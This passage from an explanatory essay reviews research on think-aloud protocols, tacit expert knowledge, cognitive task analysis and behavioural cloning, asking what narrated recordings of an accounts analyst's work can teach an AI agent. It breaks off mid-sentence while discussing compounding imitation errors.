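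Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty gave 80 people a mixture of insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Half the people worked silently. Speaking did more harm on the spatial problems than on the verbal ones. Gilhooly and colleagues have suggested that the 1993 insight problems may simply have been more spatial. In a student thesis, *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving* (2026), Nkenguruke found that neither thinking aloud nor explaining significantly changed how many problems people solved, but the study had only 28 participants.

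Fox and colleagues found that the average effect of thinking aloud stayed near zero even after they accounted for whether a task was mainly visual. This gives some reason to doubt that speech interferes more with modelling an object in Blender than with checking a contract, as it might if spatial work is easier to disrupt.

In a related effect called verbal overshadowing, describing something that is hard to put into words can impair memory of it. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. People who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who did an unrelated task. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published a replication by many laboratories following a common plan, which found a smaller effect that depended heavily on timing. The drop was 4 points when people described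 the robber straight after the video, and 16 points when they did so 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up.

Describing a face from memory is different from thinking aloud, so the finding about faces doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. But people narrating their work also stop to describe things, so an analyst who describes an odd signature on one invoice might be a little worse at recognising it on the next.

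### When people have to give reasons

In commercial usability tests, where an evaluator listens as people try out a website or program, participants often give reasons and reactions as well as their passing thoughts. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) called this "relaxed" thinking aloud and compared it with the classic kind and with silence. Eight participants looked things up on the websites of television stations and bookshops. According to a review by MeasuringU, a user-research firm, tasks took about 37% longer with classic thinking aloud and 85% longer with relaxed. Everyone did the relaxed version in the second session, when the silent tasks also took longer, so some of the difference may be due to the order.

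Classic thinking aloud changed little except how long the tasks took. But when people thought aloud in the relaxed style, they moved around the websites more, spread their gaze more widely and reported a higher mental workload. In training data, a trajectory would include the extra page visits as if they were part of the task.

Having to give reasons can also change people's strategy. MeasuringU describes a 1990 experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which people solved problems such as finding which of 16 factories was polluting a river by testing for one pollutant at a time. They needed fewer tests if they had been taught an efficient method and had to justify each test aloud. People who spoke took about 62% longer than those who didn't. Perhaps having to justify each test made people apply the method they had been taught. If so, an analyst who explains every step may follow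 her firm's written procedures more closely than usual, and the recording will make the procedures look more important to her decisions than they normally are.

Giving reasons doesn't always help. Hertzum and Holmegaard discuss a simulation of fighting a forest fire in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who worked silently. The results for those who simply thought aloud were in between, and not significantly different from either group's.

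Explaining a preference can distort it too. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with expert tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had focused on qualities that were easy to name and adjusted their preferences to match. An expert who judges partly by feel might similarly choose the option that is easiest to defend on the recording.

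A developer can't fully avoid this by asking people only to think aloud. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, notes that people in several studies started explaining things even though the researchers wanted only their passing thoughts.

### From minutes to hours

Most of these tasks took minutes, whereas the analyst's takes an afternoon. Hertzum's 2024 meta-analysis, which covers some of the longer tasks, compares people who spoke while using a product with people who used it silently and commented afterwards. Success rates were similar across 16 comparisons with 520 people. In nine comparisons with 270 people, speaking lengthened the tasks by 0.43 standard deviations. Even in this meta-analysis, the longest tasks took about 50 minutes with speech and 41 without.

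People who record their own work at home also seem to slow down. In ten studies with 423 people, MeasuringU found that simple website tasks took an average of 312 seconds with speech and 267 without, an increase of 17%. If the same proportion held for six hours of accounts-checking, narration would add about an hour. An analyst with a fixed deadline might make up that time by leaving out checks she would normally make.

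MeasuringU also found that asking people to think aloud roughly doubles the number who drop out, so some of the 17% may reflect who agreed to speak. This selection is a problem for training data even if speaking doesn't change anyone's work. If people who are comfortable narrating tend to work more deliberately, narrated recordings will over-represent deliberate workers.

Ordinary work also involves interruptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard interrupted participants with a small matching task every 15 to 25 seconds during most of their code-breaking tasks. People who were thinking aloud took 3.71 seconds to deal with each interruption, against 3.38 for the silent group, perhaps because they noticed it later or needed longer to switch. When the interruptions were purely visual, the people thinking aloud solved 63% of the codes and the silent group 39%. Without interruptions, they took 108 seconds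 to solve a code, against 74 for the silent group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. None of the explanations that Hertzum and Holmegaard considered fits all these results, and some of them may be due to chance.

The same experiment gives a little evidence about fatigue. Sessions lasted 2.1 hours on average, and the people thinking aloud did no worse toward the end. But they were solving short puzzles and could take breaks, which is much less tiring than talking through an afternoon of accounting.

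There is also little evidence about experts. Speaking might disrupt a skilled person more than a beginner, by drawing attention to steps that normally run automatically. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* tested this by having high- and low-skill golfers take 30 putts each. Neither thinking aloud nor explaining made their putting worse. This is encouraging, but a putt takes only seconds, and the golfer doesn't have to remember what happened many actions earlier, as someone doing a long task does.

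None of these studies compared professionals doing hours of their usual work with and without narration. There is strong evidence that thinking aloud is harmless during short tasks, but the same claim about long tasks is mostly extrapolation.

Even when the questions are saved for later, they can change the work. In one usability study that Hertzum describes, people who commented after each task worked more slowly and made more errors than those who commented only at the end of the session. An analyst who knows she will have to explain her work on each set of files may start preparing the explanation while she is still working on them.

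### Knowing that someone will watch

Even a silent recording can change behaviour. Double and Birney note that people generally do more of what they think is good and less of what they think is bad when someone is measuring them. Researchers have used measurement to get people to exercise more or smoke less. An analyst who knows that strangers will review her screen may open the bank charges to check the £310, when she would otherwise have scrolled on.

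A listener might strengthen this effect. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, lists as a possible limitation that doctors who think aloud to a researcher on the telephone may shape their answers to look good. The study doesn't measure this.

Removing the listener may not help much. *What Do Thinking-Aloud Participants Say?* (Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen, 2015) compared seven people who had a moderator in the room with seven who recorded themselves, in sessions of about 26 minutes. The two groups said largely similar things. However, the people working alone had also been told to think aloud for a recording, so they still had an audience.

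### Showing versus doing

People deliberately change their actions when they want someone to learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. One group just tried to score well. The other group was told that an observer would watch their moves, and that the observer would then have to use what they learned on a different grid. This second group chose moves that made the rules clearer, such as stepping on safe colours they had no need to cross.

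Ho and colleagues describe this with a model in two parts. Write R for the rules, j for a route, and P_do(j | R) for the probability that someone who knows the rules and just wants to score well takes that route. An observer who sees the route can work backwards to the rules:

P(R | j) ∝ P_do(j | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is how likely the observer thought the rules were beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A person who is teaching prefers routes that lead the observer to the right answer:

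P_show(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α

The number α describes how strongly the teacher favours informative routes.

Suppose one route crosses yellow tiles and another avoids them. Someone who is just playing takes the yellow route 40% of the time if yellow is safe and 1% of the time if stepping on it loses points. An observer who starts out undecided will be about 98% sure that yellow is safe after seeing someone take the yellow route, but only about 38% sure after seeing them take the other. With α = 1, a teacher who knows that yellow is safe will therefore take the yellow route about 72% of the time, instead of 40%.

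The extra detours help a learner trying to work out the rules. Ho and colleagues found that standard algorithms for inferring a person's goals from their actions learned better from people who were showing how to do a task than from people who were just doing it, even though these algorithms assume that the person is just doing the task.

The same detours can mislead a learner that copies actions. In the example, an agent trained by behavioural cloning would cross the yellow tiles 72% of the time, although the demonstrator would normally cross them 40% of the time. An analyst teaching a trainee might stop at the £310, open the bank charges and point out the matching entry. The trainee would understand that small gaps like this are usually charges and don't need to be looked up each time, but a model that clones the analyst's actions may look up every one.

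A learner can also make the opposite mistake. If it assumes that it is watching a lesson, it may read a message into ordinary behaviour. If the analyst closes the stock file without comment only because she is in a hurry, the learner might conclude that she meant to teach that stock figures don't matter.

To avoid both mistakes, a model needs information about what the person was trying to do when they made the recording. If a developer mixes coaching sessions with silent recordings of everyday work without labeling them, the model will have difficulty distinguishing a detour made for a student from a step the task required.

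## What do experts leave out?

Even an expert who is trying to teach and explains her work aloud leaves things out. She skips some steps because they seem too obvious to mention, and others because she no longer notices taking them. A developer can recover the obvious steps by asking about them, but asking won't recover knowledge the expert can't put into words.

### Knowing more than one can tell

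Most discussions of knowledge that experts can't put into words start from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave cycling and swimming as examples. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea how she keeps her balance. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

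Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. People can describe what they are attending to, but they may be unable to describe the many details they rely on to attend to it. For example, someone reading a letter attends to its meaning and relies on the shapes of the words. Polanyi added that focusing entirely on one detail destroys its meaning, so asking the analyst which features of a ledger made the bookkeeping look careless could disturb the judgement.

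### Unsaid or unsayable

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by watching scientists try to copy each other's work. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examined laboratories that were building a new type of gas laser. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that the journals contained very good information about how to build one, but everyone who relied on the articles failed. The only people who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser.

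This could mean that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down, or just that nobody had written it down. A later case shows how easy it is to confuse the two. For about twenty years, Western laboratories couldn't reproduce Russian physicists' measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. The Russians hung each crystal from a fine greased thread. Their papers mentioned the grease but not where it came from, according to an editorial in Nature. After years of trying different lubricants, the Western researchers realised that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

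One sentence would have conveyed most of this know-how, although the editorial describes it as something that can pass between people only through direct contact. A video of the laboratory would also have shown it, but a viewer might have thought the man was scratching his nose. How much grease to use was probably harder to describe.

Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge broadly enough to include both cases, as knowledge or abilities that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulae or diagrams. Collins later divided it into three types, which Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, lists as relational, somatic and collective:

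- Relational knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. The source of the grease is an example.
- Somatic knowledge depends on a person's body and brain. A physicist could write out the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but a learner couldn't ride by following the equations.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Cycling through city traffic requires a feel for what local drivers expect, which differs between cities and changes over time.

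Collins thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", and much of what is missing from the analyst's recording does seem ordinary. If she ignores discrepancies below a certain cut-off, that knowledge is relational, because she could state the cut-off in a few words. Her ability to spot an odd payment at a glance is closer to somatic knowledge. Knowing how bluntly she can question a director without offending the company is collective knowledge, and a language model may already have learned some of it from other accountants' writing.

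### How practice removes steps from view

Psychologists use the word automaticity for what happens to a skill after long practice. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) summarises the usual account. Beginners rely on declarative knowledge, the facts and instructions they can hold in mind and state. With practice this becomes procedural knowledge, which they use faster and largely without awareness, and the separate steps blend together. Experts then leave out steps when they teach because they no longer have conscious access to them.

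This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report only what has passed through short-term memory. In her first month, the analyst might have subtracted one total from the other, opened the bank charges, found an entry for £310 and gone back to the ledger. Years later, she recognizes the size of the gap and keeps scrolling. She can't report the comparison with the bank charges because she no longer makes it.

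If a trainee asks an expert how she checks a ledger, the expert may well describe the steps she followed in her own first month. Those steps are sound, and a model that learned them might do the job well. But it would be learning a beginner's method, and it could stop on pages where the expert wouldn't.

### Surgeons who were asked to leave nothing out

Much of the evidence on what experts omit comes from surgery. In the study closest to a narrated recording, Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, while a junior doctor watched. They told the surgeons to "think out loud" and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Because the surgeons were teaching, they were explaining rather than thinking aloud.

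Three surgeons, whose department considered them outstanding teachers, were filmed describing a colonoscopy as they performed it. Afterward, they described it again from memory, and an interviewer reviewed the film and questioned them about their thinking. This is a form of cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews and observation to identify the cues and decisions behind skilled work. From these interviews, the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. While performing the colonoscopy, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%. They had described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

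*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure, and recruited three more surgeons to help compile a complete list of steps. The list had 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

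The researchers also interviewed the three experts. On average, the experts described 20 of the 46 items without prompting and 31 with prompting. They could therefore describe the 11 items they had first left out, though some of those descriptions may have been reconstructions rather than memories. Even with prompting, the average expert left out 15 items, so a developer who interviewed only one expert would have missed about a third of the list.

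For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the femoral artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them. The researchers interviewed the remaining surgeon, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis. An eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description. The four surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

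### What the 70% figure measures

The finding came from at most nine surgeons describing one operation on the femoral artery, but later papers have stated it more broadly. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, cite Clark and colleagues for the claim that experts omitted almost 70% of the information novices need, which is a much broader category than decisions. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in their review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, write that medical experts in general typically fail to describe about 70% of the decisions a task requires.

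Clark and colleagues also report that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete and accurate than recall. This is different from finding that recall omits 70% of decisions. If surgeons recall 30 decisions out of 100, a method that is 70% more complete finds 51, while a method that finds all 100 is more than three times as complete.

All the percentages depend on how the researchers built the complete list. In the colonoscopy study, the list came from the same three surgeons whose teaching the researchers judged against it, and only one analyst interviewed them. In the shunt study, the description from cognitive task analysis came from a single surgeon. If the researchers also scored the others against it, that surgeon was bound to look complete, and any colleague with a different but equally good technique would have lost marks. The cricothyrotomy list is a better standard because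 three more surgeons contributed to it. But with only five decisions and three experts, the 73% is 11 omissions out of 15 chances. Even if those chances were independent, which they aren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

An omission rate measured against such a list can also be too low or too high. The list contains only what experts eventually managed to say, so if surgeons make decisions that none of them can describe, the real rate is higher. If the surgeons reconstructed some steps in the interview that they don't normally take, the real rate is lower. None of these studies measured how much surgical knowledge can't be put into words, because that knowledge could not have been on the list.

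Free recall also differs from narration during the task. A surgeon who is asked how to do an operation has to retrieve the general procedure from memory, while one who narrates as she operates can see the patient, which helps her remember each step. Clark and colleagues found that surgeons recalled more when they had visual aids and instruments. But a narrator has little reason to mention decisions that don't come up. The colonoscopy list included choosing between two types of wire loop for removing growths. A surgeon whose patient had no growths might reasonably have said nothing about the loops, and the researchers would presumably have counted this as an omission.

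In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described slightly less of the procedure when teaching it than when recalling it without prompting. Based on the averages, they described about 18 of the 46 items while teaching and 20 while recalling.

For recorded office work, the figures for omitted decisions are more relevant than those for omitted actions, because a screen recording captures the clicks but doesn't show that an analyst considered opening a file and chose not to. Even allowing for the small samples, these figures are worrying, because all three colonoscopy surgeons left out more than half the decisions while trying to be thorough.

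Interviews also leave things out. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four transplant surgeons, who sometimes struggled to recall particular operations. The surgeons explained that they didn't remember cases where their expertise had helped them avoid a complication. The analyst's scroll at action 58 is similarly forgettable, since she decided that nothing needed doing and nothing happened.

### Does the missing knowledge help learners?

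Interviews with experts can probably produce knowledge that is useful to beginners, not just plausible stories. In one study that Zehnder and colleagues describe, researchers asked experienced nurses how they recognised early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborn babies. About 36% of the cues the nurses used were missing from the medical literature and training materials, and instructors later added them. But the interviews put only part of the nurses' knowledge into words. One of the new cues was "sick eyes", and a student who reads that phrase still has to see some babies before she knows what it means.

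Training based on cognitive task analysis seems to work better than ordinary instruction. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis across several fields in which the average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average learner with this training ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. The effect varied a lot with the method and setting, and the number of studies was fairly small.

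A newer review, *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021), covers only surgery and included 12 studies with 327 participants. The training improved surgical trainees' knowledge of the procedure by 1.36 standard deviations and their technical performance by 2.06. The second figure would put the average trainee ahead of about 98% of those with conventional training, which is hard to believe as a typical effect. Each estimate combined only four trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias, partly because the original study protocols weren't available. Only one of the 12 studies looked at outcomes for patients.

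Medical students gained less from the training, which did not improve their technical performance in the two studies that involved only students. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience before they can use what experts know about difficult decisions.

These results are good evidence that the interviews produce useful teaching material, but weaker evidence that the material describes how experts think. The courses present a procedure as a clear sequence of steps, and Edwards and colleagues think this structure also helps learners. A well-organised textbook method could improve a beginner's work even if no expert had used it for years.

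### Guidance from 320 tutoring conversations

A developer could have a language model look for experts' knowledge in what they do, instead of asking them for it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They used existing conversations between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a mistake by the child. Every conversation came with the original novice tutor's reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later for researchers.

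In one example, a child is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and the child answers ten. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

The researchers who collected the expert replies had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the interviews into a three-step framework. A tutor identifies the type of error, picks a strategy from one list and then picks the intention behind it from another. Cho and colleagues used this framework to represent what experts can articulate. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One version required three steps, like the experts' framework, and another allowed any number. For comparison,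 the model also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations.

Cho and colleagues tested each set of guidance in two ways. First, they had GPT-4o use it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then they recruited people online who had never tutored maths, gave each of them one set of guidance or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. Each score averaged usefulness and caring, and the scores for GPT-4o's own replies also included how human they sounded.

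| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guidance that could have any number of steps did best in both tests. It beat the experts' framework by 0.25 points for the model's replies and 0.52 points for the novices', and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used it scored slightly higher than the experts on average, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they had caught up.

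Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi, because the model appeared to find knowledge in the experts' behaviour that the experts had not put into words. However, most of the improvement was in caring. Among novices, the new guidance raised caring by 0.82 points over the experts' framework, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. In the model's replies, caring rose by 0.45 points and usefulness rose by 0.17, though the usefulness gain narrowly missed significance.

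One reason may be the second of the guidance's eight steps, which was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices who used the guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was just one of ten named strategies. Any teacher could have told a beginner to start with some praise, so this looks like relational knowledge that the interviews failed to bring out, or that the framework listed without emphasis. The framework also offers a menu of options, while the eight-step guidance gives direct instructions, so a fairer test would have asked the four experts to write eight instructions for a beginner.

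Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o human-written advice, using general tips on handling wrong answers from two American college websites. Overall, its replies did not differ significantly from those it wrote with the guidance from the conversations. The tips scored as high or higher on caring, but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. This usefulness gap is the study's best evidence that the model's guidance contained something specific to teaching maths. It doesn't show that this came from the experts, because GPT-4o's training had already covered a lot about teaching maths.

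Results with other models also cast doubt on whether the conversations were essential. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance from the conversations again beat the experts' framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without the conversations. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' framework did better.

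The scoring, which GPT-4o did, is another weakness. Eight people with tutoring experience checked it by rating 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o also scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than the replies it wrote without guidance. The unguided model may have been about as good as an expert teacher at this, or the scoring may have missed much of what makes an expert's reply better. Repeating the scoring with Grok, another company's model, gave similar results, but both models could make the same errors. Nobody measured whether children learned more from the replies.

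Maths tutoring is also an unusually favourable case. A reader can infer a good deal about an expert's strategy from a short text reply, but almost nothing from the analyst's scroll. Cho and colleagues note that expert behaviour may be harder to observe in fields such as negotiation.

Cho and colleagues also measured how good the replies were, not how closely they matched what the experts would have done. In the cookie example, both the novice and the expert praised the child, but only the expert decided to draw a picture. The guidance is to use an example or analogy for every mistake, with no criteria for when a drawing would work better than a question. If the guidance had captured the experts' decision processes, it should help someone predict which kind of help an expert would give for a new mistake, but Cho and colleagues didn't test that.

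## What can a learner recover from actions alone?

Experts leave out so much when they explain their work that a developer might ignore what they say and train only on what they do. Behavioural cloning began partly for this reason. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, wrote that people who control something in real time, such as an aircraft, ordinarily can't communicate their skill, but that a program could construct rules that behave similarly if given enough samples of what they do.

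Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, had tried a simple version of learning from actions alone by 1969. As Michie recalls in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, he and a colleague, R. A. Chambers, used the task of balancing a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. Their program sorted situations into boxes, and in each box it made whichever push the person had favoured there. They expected it to outperform the person it copied, because it would average out that person's errors.

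### Learning to fly from a log file

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied the idea to a flight simulator. According to a later paper, Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 events. A program then turned each pilot's log into if-then rules. One pilot's take-off rule was to pull back hard on the stick once the plane was moving, until its nose was 4 degrees above the horizon. The rules flew the plane very smoothly because the program had discarded many of the pilots' inconsistent movements. Michie calls this the clean-up effect.

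The researchers supplied much of the structure themselves. They divided the flight into seven stages, had the program learn separate rules for each, and wrote the code that decided when to move to the next stage. They also had to guess what the pilots were reacting to. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden, so the researchers paired each action with the situation slightly before it. But pilots often prepare a response before the event happens, and Bain and Sammut concede that there was no way to know what the stimulus had been.

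The resulting rules contained no goals, and Bain and Sammut report that clones like these could fail entirely in situations outside the recordings. Michie gives an example from a game in which players balance a pole on a cart and score mainly by crossing the middle of the track. An expert stayed near the middle, and small errors and corrections carried the cart back and forth across it. The clone also stayed near the middle but balanced the pole more steadily, without the expert's errors, so it didn't cross often and its score was low.

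### Two rules that fit every action

Modern systems use neural networks instead of if-then rules, but the training objective is still to match the recorded actions. A model's score is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to those actions, now across many recordings. The highest possible score is zero, which a model reaches if it gives every recorded action a probability of 1.

Suppose a developer has recordings of the analyst dealing with 72 discrepancies between invoices and payments:

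| | Long-standing supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | Scrolls on (60 cases) | No cases |
| Over £1,000 | No cases | Stops and queries it (12 cases) |

One rule that fits is to ignore discrepancies under £1,000. Another is to ignore discrepancies with long-standing suppliers. Both have zero error, but if a £4,000 discrepancy came up with a supplier of twenty years, an agent following the first rule would query it and one following the second would ignore it. Two more rules also fit. The analyst might query any discrepancy that is large or involves a new supplier, or only those that meet both conditions.

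Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The number of explanations grows very quickly with the number of facts involved. Ten yes-or-no facts about a discrepancy can combine in 1,024 ways. If the recordings cover 200 of these combinations, 2⁸²⁴ different rules fit them perfectly, a number with 249 digits. A preference for simple rules will exclude most of these, but it won't help with the analyst, because a rule based on size and a rule based on supplier are about equally simple.

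A thousand more recordings with the same pattern wouldn't help either. Developers usually test a trained model by checking whether it predicts recordings they set aside, but both rules would pass that test perfectly.

### Inferring what she wants

A developer may also want to know what the analyst is trying to achieve, for example to build an agent that avoids her mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the developer can't infer this from her behaviour without assuming something about how rational she is.

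They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's skill and biases. Together they produce the policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows π completely. The learner can then predict what the analyst would do about the £4,000 discrepancy, so it no longer faces the problem in the table. But every R is still compatible with her behaviour, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into π. For example, she might want the lender to make sound loans and be good at helping, or she might want to ruin the lender and be very bad at it.

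The second story sounds far-fetched, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three silly explanations are about as simple as any:

- She wants nothing, and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- In every situation, she wants only to do the exact thing she does.
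- In every situation, she wants to avoid the exact thing she does, and always picks the action she wants least.

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of π. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the description, so the opposite of the correct explanation is about as simple as the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that an explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is.

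The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is very short. People infer each other's aims all the time and often agree, so the argument doesn't show that such inference is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that a learner needs some of those assumptions too.

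Adding the analyst's narration doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. Her remark that a gap is "too small to matter" is evidence about her aims only if the learner assumes she usually describes them honestly and with some accuracy. That assumption is sensible, but a developer has to supply it separately from the recordings.

### Copying the brake light

A learner can also go wrong by relying on something that accompanies an action without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a model that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts most of the braking in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't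 brake for a pedestrian. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks learned to predict unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act for themselves, the networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information played worse even though it predicted the demonstrations better.

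The same pattern appears in earlier results on simulated driving by Wang and colleagues. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove much worse. It covered 46% less distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38 on average, though the number of collisions varied a lot, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

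Office recordings often show the effects of a person's earlier actions, which a model can mistake for reasons to take the next one. Suppose the accounting software highlights a payment when the analyst selects it, and she then opens three supporting documents. A model could learn to open documents whenever a payment is highlighted, without learning which payments to select. *OpenCUA* takes its still frame from before each click, so the highlight would not appear in the frame for the click that selects the payment, but it would still be visible in the frames for the next three steps.

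The previous action can mislead a model in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. If the analyst scrolls 20 times and then clicks on a payment, a model that always repeats the last action gets 19 of the 20 actions after the first scroll right. It misses the click, where she made a decision.

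Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that such models have low error on recordings but perform poorly when they act. A developer therefore has to let the model act or change the situation to detect the problem. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any of many guesses about which features mattered. They then narrowed the guesses by asking an expert about situations where the guesses led to different actions, or by trying them out and comparing scores. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting situation, which requires no further questions to the expert.

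### When the expert knows something the learner can't see

Suppose the analyst learns by phone whether each company's lender holds the factory as security, and half of the lenders do. She closes the stock file when the lender holds the factory and examines the stock in detail when it doesn't. If nothing on the screen shows which case applies, a clone can only learn to do each half the time, so it will do the wrong thing for half of the companies.

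The clone should ask the lender, but it has no example to copy because the analyst already knows the answer and never asks during the recordings. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proposes this difference in knowledge as one explanation of why imitating a more intelligent teacher can produce a worse agent. Its remedy is to let the learner rely less on imitation where the teacher's extra knowledge makes imitation unhelpful, and more on the rewards from its own attempts. The paper reports tests on thirteen tasks, mainly navigation, where a program could quickly calculate the shortest path and act as the expert, but the work of checking accounts is harder to score automatically.

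Hidden information can also make a model misread its own actions, a problem that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls a delusion. In the recordings, the analyst closes the stock file early only when the factory is security, so closing it is perfect evidence about the loan:

P(factory is security | analyst closed the file) = 1

The clone's choice to close the file is effectively random, so the probability that the loan is secured is still 0.5. But the clone predicts what comes next from the history so far, and in the recordings this history always belonged to a secured loan. It may then write in its report that the factory covers the debt. To avoid this, a model has to treat its own actions as choices it made, not as evidence about facts it couldn't see.

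Narration could help here even if the analyst is a poor judge of her own reasoning. She only needs to mention the phone call.

### One error in a hundred

Long tasks give a clone more chances to go wrong. If it makes an error on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, it will complete the analyst's 240 actions without an error only about 9% of the time (0.99²⁴⁰). To do so 90% of the time, it would have to make no more than about one error in 2,300 steps.

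An error can also lead to more errors. If the clone opens the wrong company's ledger, it may see combinations of documents that the analyst never had on her screen, and there is no recorded action to guide it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

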